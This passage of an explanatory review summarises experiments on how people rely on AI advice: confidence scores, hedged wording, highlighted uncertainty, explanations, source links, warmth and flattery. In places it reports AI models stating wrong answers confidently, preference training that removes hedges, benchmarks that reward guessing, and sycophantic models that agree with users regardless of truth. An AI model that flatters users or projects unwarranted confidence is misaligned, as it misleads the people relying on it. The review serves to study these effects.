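Someone who always switched to the AI's answer would have gained only about 5 points. People with matched scores gained more than twice that, so they must have been fairly good at choosing which advice to take. Scores 10 points too high or too low removed much of this advantage.

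Without support, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified it as such, and most thought the AI's confidence was appropriate. With support, about three-quarters recognized the miscalibration, but this barely improved their accuracy. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. They also rated its answers as less accurate than people in the first experiment had, although its accuracy was the same.

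A well-informed user would have subtracted 10 points from each of the overconfident AI's scores and kept using them. Participants instead seem to have concluded that an AI with miscalibrated scores is a bad one. The support may have encouraged this, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap is twice as large as the real one, so anyone who adjusted the scores by that amount would have corrected too much.

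#### Learning to read a miscalibrated score

People can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence scores if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had more dots and its confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful information. Over 50 trials, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with ordinary scores, from 55% to 87% with overconfident ones and from 62% to 88% with underconfident ones.

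Li and Steyvers describe how people read a score with the equation

log-odds(perceived accuracy) = b + w × log-odds(stated confidence)

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The intercept b is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and the slope w is how strongly she responds to the score. After each trial, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Participants began with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. Someone with those values would take a score of 20% to mean about 41%, 50% to mean 65%, and 90% to mean 89%. So before gaining experience, people may trust low-confidence answers more than the scores warrant.

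In a fourth group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the participants never learned the rule, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed did stop trusting high scores, but their w fell to about zero on average, which means they were ignoring the scores.

The conditions were much more favorable than those of a chatbot. The scores were informative enough for an ideal observer to be right 97% of the time, participants had no opinion of their own to defend, and they got immediate feedback on every answer. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, so they are more like Li and colleagues' first groups, who mostly failed to notice that the scores were miscalibrated.

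#### High confidence in wrong answers

Confidence scores that are all off by the same amount stay in the same order. Users are worse off when individual scores are misleading, as Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), did the opposite on seven, and was medium on five. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

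The fitting labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "well-calibrated", are closer to a perfect sorting of right answers from wrong ones. No real system could produce them, because a system that could identify its wrong answers could withhold them. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the gain better calibration would produce. All participants also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles.

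People followed the labels even though they were almost worthless. Only 8 of the 15 labels showing high or low confidence matched whether the answer was correct. In a pilot study, people had solved only about 26% of such puzzles unaided, so most participants would have done better to ignore the labels and accept every answer. Participants also rated the AI's help as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 out of 4) than when it was low (1.87). Their ratings differed much less between labels that fitted the answer (2.21) and labels that didn't (2.09). A developer who chose a display based on how useful people found it would therefore have an incentive to make the model sound confident.

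### After a few confident errors

Misleading scores can also affect how people treat later, accurate ones. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. For each question, they decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

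One group saw informative confidence scores throughout. In another, the AI gave five wrong answers with high confidence after the tenth question, and then its scores were informative again for the remaining 45. The second group bet about 5 cents at a time, compared with 7 in the first. They judged the AI correctly less often (78% compared with 89%) and earned 4.0 cents per question afterwards instead of 5.2. Five right answers with low confidence lowered bets less, but still cut earnings to 4.2 cents.

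A follow-up varied the number of confident errors. One error did not reliably lower people's bets, but nine reduced later earnings from 5.3 to 2.9 cents per question. After the fortieth question, people who had seen several errors were generally better at telling when the AI was right than they had been soon after the errors, but they still bet cautiously. Lee and Moray's operators similarly took several trials to regain trust in a repaired pump.

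Distrust also spread between topics. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell for that type of question and by a little over half as much for the other. Some spread was reasonable, because both kinds of answer appeared to come from one system.

The whole game took an average of 6.7 minutes, so "lasting" here means for the rest of a short session. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the damage. Participants also found out immediately when the AI had been confidently wrong, while chatbot users often don't.

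### Highlighted words and scored steps

A single confidence score can suit a reply that makes one claim, but it can't show which claim is wrong in a reply that makes ten. Several groups have therefore tried to show which parts of a reply are uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three such displays with an ordinary reply, using four equal groups totaling 192 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prewritten replies from OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, and half of these replies were wrong. They could follow links in the reply or search the web before deciding.

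One group saw a bar with a single score for the whole reply. Another saw a diagram that split the reply into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw the text with uncertain words highlighted in red, darker for greater uncertainty.

| | No scores | Whole reply | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
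| Searched the web | 34.2% | no reliable change | 24.7% | no reliable change |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no reliable change | 31.8% | no reliable change |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

No display reliably changed accuracy. Highlighting words in red made people agree with the AI more often, though it might have been expected to make them more cautious. They agreed with 88.6% of right replies, up from 82.7% without highlighting, and with 57.3% of wrong ones, up from 51.7%. Their ability to tell right replies from wrong ones (d′ in signal detection theory) barely changed, from about 0.9 to 1.0, but they became more willing to accept replies.

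A likely reason is that most words in a fluent reply are predictable, so they stay unmarked, and readers may assume unmarked text has been checked. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that the cues provide local reassurance. Some participants used the red words as a guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

The extra agreement had no effect on accuracy here because half the replies were wrong. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 86% with highlighted words and 81% without. The gain would come from accepting more replies, whether right or wrong, and a display that only praised the chatbot could produce it too.

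The scored steps, by contrast, cut searches by more than a quarter and link clicks by more than two-fifths without raising agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. It would be a poor substitute, because the scores came from the same model as the reply. But people who saw the diagram searched for 33.9% of the wrong replies and only 15.7% of the right ones, while those without scores showed no reliable difference. The searches people skipped may therefore have been mostly unnecessary. This is weak evidence at best, because the remaining searches did not make people more accurate.

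The format and source of the scores also varied together in this experiment. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the others were percentages the model generated for its own confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as current practice, and they chose not to select replies for the quality of their scores. The results therefore describe these displays as a developer might build them, but can't show whether people would ignore accurate highlighting. The questions were also hard enough that checking often failed. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got half of them right.

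#### What people like

People's opinions of highlighting are much more favourable than these results. For *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed 208 IBM employees a question, a reply containing errors and a source text to check it against. They then showed the same reply marked in six ways, using colours or numbers to show how well single words or whole phrases matched the source. Participants most liked the version that coloured every phrase, from red for false to green for true.

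Nearly all the markings raised trust in the AI that had supposedly written the reply. In the first of two experiments, average trust rose from 2.6 out of 7 to between 3.2 and 3.6, although about half of the reply was false. Trust fell among the few people who had at first thought the reply accurate and rose among the rest, which Do and colleagues interpret as calibration. The pattern could also be partly statistical, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more average one the next time. A system that marks its own falsehoods in red is more trustworthy in only one respect, so it is hard to say how much trust it deserves.

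Participants in the first experiment also rated replies with coloured phrases as easier to check than plain text (4.7 out of 7, compared with 4.3). In the second experiment, which used new questions and 104 new participants, this difference was too small to be reliable, and participants rated replies with numbers attached to single words as harder to check than plain text.

The larger limitation is that participants in the study by Do and colleagues didn't have to find errors. The study measured preference, trust and how easy checking felt, and the researchers built the markings knowing where the errors were. Villavicencio and colleagues used scores from a real model and measured what people did. Together, the studies suggest that people can like a display and find it helpful without it helping them answer correctly, though the experiments differed in too many ways to prove this. Researchers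 have also compared highlighting with plain disclaimers, which work by making people more cautious in general.

### Uncertainty about what?

More detail about uncertainty might help if it told people what kind of doubt they faced. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice from an AI with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a lot. Both amounts improved participants' understanding of the AI and their mental workload, which in turn improved their reliance on it. Jaki and colleagues recommend the moderate amount, emphasising that a lot of information, unlike the moderate amount, did not make the system seem more transparent. But perceived transparency had no significant effect on reliance, so their case against giving more detail looks weak.

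The reason given for an AI's uncertainty also affects how much people rely on the AI. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Some were told that its predictions were uncertain because of randomness in the data, and others that they were uncertain because of limits in what the model had learned. Both messages reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing no uncertainty, and the message about randomness reduced it more.

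That looks like the wrong way round if the aim is accuracy. Two customers with identical records may run up very different bills because one of them breaks a leg. Nobody can predict that from the records, so a user who replaces the AI's estimate with her own will usually do no better. But when the model's training data include few customers with a rare disease, a nurse who has treated such patients may know something the data don't show. Her judgment is most useful in that case, but a score of 60% on its own would look the same in both cases.

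## How do wording and manner change trust?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge from the prose alone whether a model's answer is right. They showed 301 US participants 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and gpt-4o-mini answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

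The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For exam questions, confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other three letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They scored both sets of estimates for calibration and discrimination. To measure calibration, they sorted the estimates into bins (such as 80% to 90%) and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

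expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of estimates in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a reader gives half the answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of those are right. She gives the other half a 60% chance, and 50% of those are right. Her error is the average difference between the chance she gave and the share that were right, which is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.20. The "calibration gap" is how much larger this error is for people than for the model.

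For discrimination they used AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The "discrimination gap" is how far people fall short of the model on this measure. Each cell below gives the calibration error, then the AUROC:

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
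| gpt-4o-mini | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people did only a little better than guessing, although the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right.

The discrimination gap is better evidence of a problem than the calibration gap. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made them harder than usual. For example, gpt-4o-mini was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions but 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who expected 85% accuracy, which was correct for the larger sample, would have looked overconfident by 22 points.

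### Longer answers

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones were 24 to 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). This fits Chaiken's idea that readers may take length as a sign of thoroughness.

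### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The explanations in the second experiment also began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" 65% to 75%, and "sure" anything higher.

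In the remaining data, the discrimination gap shrank by about a third for PaLM 2, a half for gpt-4o-mini and two-thirds for GPT-3.5. The calibration gap shrank by about half for PaLM 2 and by more for the other two models.

These figures are probably optimistic. No participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the improvement for GPT-3.5 was a little over half as large. The prompts also changed more than the tone, because they asked the model to explain why it was unsure. On a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might end up with different velocities. Participants may have been reacting to the physics error as well as to the words "not sure".

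Matched wording also did not make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions. Confidence scores have the same limitation.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge should be more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 US participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from July 2023 replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half the answers were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or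 impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer | Desire to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges reliably made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately than no hedges did. Impersonal hedges had similar effects, but these were too small to be reliable. This may be because people interpreted the two differently. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources.

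Still, the advantage of the first person is not well established. The first-person and impersonal hedge groups did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy. Within groups, impersonal hedges had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. First-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a reliable difference.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so participants couldn't use them to judge whether an answer was wrong. The hedges could help only by making participants more careful. When an answer had a first-person hedge, 34.1% of participants reported basing their answer on a web search, up from 23.0% without one. Participants who saw these hedges were also more accurate on questions where the system's answer was unhedged (73.6% correct) than participants who never saw a hedge, so a few hedges may have made them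 warier of all the system's answers.

Random hedging would probably do harm if the chatbot were usually right. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. If a chatbot is right a share r of the time, hedging an answer at random therefore changes accuracy by

(1 − r) × 8.4 − r × 3.0

points on average. That is a gain of 2.7 points when r is 50%, but a loss of 2.4 points when r is 95%. The break-even point is about 74%. This assumes that people would react to hedges in the same way, but it suggests that a good chatbot needs hedges that fall mainly on its wrong answers.

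Participants still often overrelied on the AI when it hedged. When a wrong answer began with a first-person hedge, they gave the same wrong answer 48% of the time, while people without the AI made those errors only about 35% of the time. The group without the AI was the most accurate overall and the fastest, but the AI was wrong half the time, which made it easier to do better without it.

### Why models have tended to sound sure

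The language models of 2023 seldom hedged unless prompted to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families on exam questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When asked to include one, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt (in 20% of answers, compared with 14%), and 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

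People tend to read a plain statement as a confident one, so a model that never mentions its confidence sounds sure of everything. In a trivia game, 25 people saw only the beginning of an AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the reply began with a plain phrase like "The answer is", as often as when it began with "I'm certain it's". When the opening was hedged, they relied on it only about 10% of the time.

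Zhou and colleagues trace much of this to training on people's preferences. Human raters compare pairs of answers. Developers train a "reward model" to predict which answer the raters would choose, then train the LLM to produce answers that score highly. One publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the GPT-3 family, earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the version trained on preferences did the reverse.

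Raters seem to have preferred answers with neither hedges nor confident phrases, and to have disliked hedges most. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, while confident phrases appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. These differences are small, and raters may sometimes have had good reason to reject hedged answers, since the answers that models hedge are more often wrong. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence of a bias against the wording itself, because the researchers varied only how the reply began.

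Capability tests may push models in the same direction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing right on each of 100 questions. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 20 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score −60 on average. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks developers already compete on, and think that adding new hallucination tests would not be enough.

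### Hedging in newer models

Later models can hedge on request, but their hedges remain hard to interpret. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to express confidence in five languages. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It hedged much more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do. But bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging. That may be reasonable, since Japanese speakers often hedge out of habit, but it means developers can't just translate a hedge that works in English.

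A model's hedges could still be useful if it used them in its own consistent way. If "perhaps" always meant 80% confidence, users could learn that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They prompted each model to hedge when uncertain, and estimated its internal confidence in each sentence by comparing repeated answers. They then defined the meaning of "perhaps" for each model and task as the average confidence across all sentences containing the word.

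These meanings changed from task to task. A phrase's meaning in one task predicted GPT-5's confidence with an average error of 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors (0.08 and 0.12), though partly because all its phrases went with nearly the same level of confidence.

Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users of such models can probably take a hedge as some sign of doubt, but have little reason to rely on the difference between "possibly" and "probably".

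Researchers are trying to train this problem away. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call it largely unresolved. They train a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence and reward it when the scores match its internal confidence. The model also has to predict what share of its scores will match, and good answers count for more if the prediction is accurate:

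bonus = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 50% and the true figure is 80%, the bonus is 0.91 rather than 1. A second LLM then rewrites the answer and turns the scores into hedges that suit the reader. Across ten tasks, the method matched stated confidence to internal confidence better than earlier methods did, without making answers less accurate. People also found its hedges more natural and helpful than those from the strongest alternative, with an average win rate of 96%. These ratings don't measure whether the hedges would help anyone decide which answers to check.

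### Does admitting doubt destroy trust?

Research on uncertainty in general gives little support for the fear that users will stop trusting a chatbot that hedges, which might lead developers to avoid hedges. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments that compared messages with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, nor did 23 of the 28 experiments individually.

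According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), the comparison text in 18 of the studies also contained some uncertainty, such as the word "maybe". That could hide a real effect. But Dries and colleagues got the same result from the seven studies without major flaws of this kind. Guo, Liu and Chen's earlier *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while communicating uncertainty about consensus lowered it by a similarly small 0.12.

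These studies cover communicators such as scientists, governments and news organisations, not chatbots in particular. Most measured trust right after a single message, but a chatbot user may read hundreds of hedged answers. Users can also easily switch to another chatbot that sounds more certain.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges did not detectably change people's beliefs about whether the system was trustworthy, but first-person hedges reduced their desire to use it. That was sensible, since the system was wrong half the time, though a company might notice only that it was losing users. First-person hedges also lowered confidence in the answers they were attached to, from 3.88 to 3.44 out of 5. Doubting one answer without thinking less of the whole system is roughly what Lee and See mean by specificity.

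### Human-likeness and warmth

A chatbot's friendly tone, human name or compliments may affect trust even though, unlike hedges and confident phrases, they don't refer to whether an answer is right. Two of the routes that Lee and See describe could explain this. A user may feel good about the chatbot (the affective route) or treat it like a familiar kind of person, such as a doctor or a friend (the analogical route).

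Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like. One is that a human name, a friendly voice or a conversational style may give a chatbot's statements more authority than they deserve. But they also note that the link between human-likeness and trust is not straightforward. They cite a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning took its advice more often. Those who credited it with feelings took its advice slightly less often. This suggests that trust depends more on which human qualities people see in a chatbot than on how human it seems overall. The study is correlational, though, so people may have thought ChatGPT intelligent because they found its advice good.

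*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment on warmth and personal touches in an AI assistant. In the study, 407 people in the UK decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4 and decided again. The assistant always used the same prewritten arguments against the experts. For some participants it was warm, praising their questions and using emojis. For others it was "contextualised", explaining its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The rest got both styles or neither.

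Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed emotional trust in the assistant, trust in its competence, or reliance on it. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

Persuasion, which the researchers measured as the fall in people's confidence in the experts, followed a different pattern. The neutral assistant without contextualisation was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone made the fall about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, but with both, the assistant was about as persuasive as with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a warm assistant and seem out of place from a neutral one, but they did not test this.

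These results don't fit well with simple versions of the affective route, in which people follow a machine because they like it. Trust in the assistant's competence was associated with more reliance and more persuasion, while emotional trust was associated with less persuasion. But the researchers measured trust after the decision, so they can't tell whether trust influenced the decision or the decision influenced trust. The assistants may also have differed too little in warmth, because participants already rated the neutral one above the midpoint. In *Chat but Verify*, however, a more conversational assistant gained more trust.

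The experiment also can't show whether anyone's trust was well placed, because neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer. It didn't include a human critic making the same arguments, so the high rate of switching may be due more to the arguments than to the fact that an AI made them.

### Flattery

Yazan and colleagues' warm assistant praised people's questions but did not agree with their opinions. Agreement may affect trust more than such praise does. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or validates them whether or not they are right. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants expressed more trust in a sycophantic model than in a non-sycophantic one. They were more confident that it was capable and reliable, and more inclined to think it moral. Yet its advice was worse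 and harmed their judgment.

A pleasant feeling could explain this, but so could ordinary learning. Users often can't check an answer, so they may count it as a success when it matches what they already think. Suppose a user is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. A chatbot that always agrees with her is also right 70% of the time, but to her it seems right every time. A better chatbot, which is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently of hers, agrees with her on only

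0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

or 66% of the questions. If she judges by agreement alone, she will trust the worse chatbot more, and using it longer won't correct the mistake. She would need some questions whose answers she can find out independently, ideally including some on which she is wrong.

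## Do explanations, visible reasoning and sources help users catch errors?

An explanation gives users something to check besides the answer. If a chatbot replies that a landlord may keep the deposit because clause 12 of the lease requires two months' notice, the tenant can read clause 12. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable, hoped that explanations would generally lead people to accept advice when the reasons made sense and reject it when they didn't.

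In early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but the explanations could have helped just by making people follow the AI more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judged hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that scored 87% by itself.

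Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was a text classifier, an older kind of system than today's chatbots. Some participants saw its answer and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted phrases for the reviews and short arguments for the law questions. The researchers wrote arguments for wrong options too, so participants sometimes read a well-written argument for a wrong answer, much as chatbot users do.

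People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but showing explanations as well as the AI's confidence score did not reliably improve performance further. With beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, as explanations helped when the AI was wrong. This may be because most people could recognise those errors unaided.

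### The cost of checking

A later account of this failure is that checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. Assessing an argument about a law-school question, for example, is nearly as hard as answering the question. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Explanations should then reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier, even if nothing forces people to engage with them.

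They give the account in words, but it amounts to a condition. An explanation turns someone who would have accepted an answer into someone who checks it when

cost of checking with the explanation < expected loss from an uncaught error < cost of checking without it

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

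The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the large mazes but made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in the small and medium ones. Written directions containing the same information did not help. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a right answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path, which made checking easier, than for the written directions.

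Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is wrong one time in five, and following its path always exposes an error. Accepting its answers unchecked loses an average of 0.2 × 50, or 10 cents, per maze. If solving a large maze takes 30 cents' worth of effort, following written directions 15 cents' worth and tracing a highlighted path 2 cents' worth, checking is worthwhile only when the path is highlighted. Someone who finds an error still has to solve the maze to earn the bonus, which lowers the value of a check to 0.2 × (50 − 30), or 4 cents, but that is still more than 2. In a small maze that takes a cent's worth of effort to solve, people would check with or without the highlighting.

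These results favour the view that people weigh effort against benefits over the view that they deliberate only after noticing a conflict, but they don't settle the matter. The highlighted path made errors easier to find, but it also made them more noticeable, since even someone who wasn't planning to check may notice a line through a wall.

The larger difficulty is that chatbots' errors are seldom as visible as a line through a maze wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations, in which every wrong answer visibly broke a rule, whereas a false account of tenancy law can be fluent and consistent throughout. Quoting the clause makes the answer easier for the tenant to check, but a paragraph of legal reasoning may not, because she would need to know the law to assess it.

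### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links separately and together. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional LLM, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in mid-2024, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves.

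The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the LLM:

| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| LLM wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Without either, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked surprising facts that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Some of the effect of explanations may be due to length, since readers tend to have more confidence in longer answers.

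Which design is best depends on how often the LLM is wrong. With half the answers wrong, people averaged 44.5% correct with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with links and 51.5% with both. If people behaved the same way with a better model, giving both would beat links alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 77% with both and 71% with links alone. But they would catch fewer of the remaining errors with both than with links alone, which matters if one of those errors concerns a drug dose.

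#### Who opens the links?

Links seem to have influenced people partly just by being there. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, yet adding links to a bare wrong answer raised participants' confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, and their rating of how well the LLM had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9.

When the LLM was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they left the links closed, and 20% if there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Even when people opened a link, they still answered these questions incorrectly 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Perhaps they didn't find the right passage. For example, a reader who opens a link to a long page about Brazil still has to find the population figure.

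Ordinary citations are often worse than these. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sohn, Hong and Park, cites an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations do not support its answer. It also describes research by Ding and colleagues in which a citation raised trust in an answer even when the source was irrelevant. People who checked an irrelevant source trusted the answer much less.

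Sohn and colleagues tested whether people would check a chatbot's sources more often when it expressed uncertainty. The chatbot answered trivia questions and gave a source that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. After opening it, they accepted about 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

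The study had only six participants, so it is weak evidence and mainly a reason to run a larger one. Its averages also imply, oddly, that people who left the source closed accepted more answers when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, though they had no obvious way to tell which it was. Still, the increase in checking fits the larger experiment on first-person hedges.

### Contradictions and gaps

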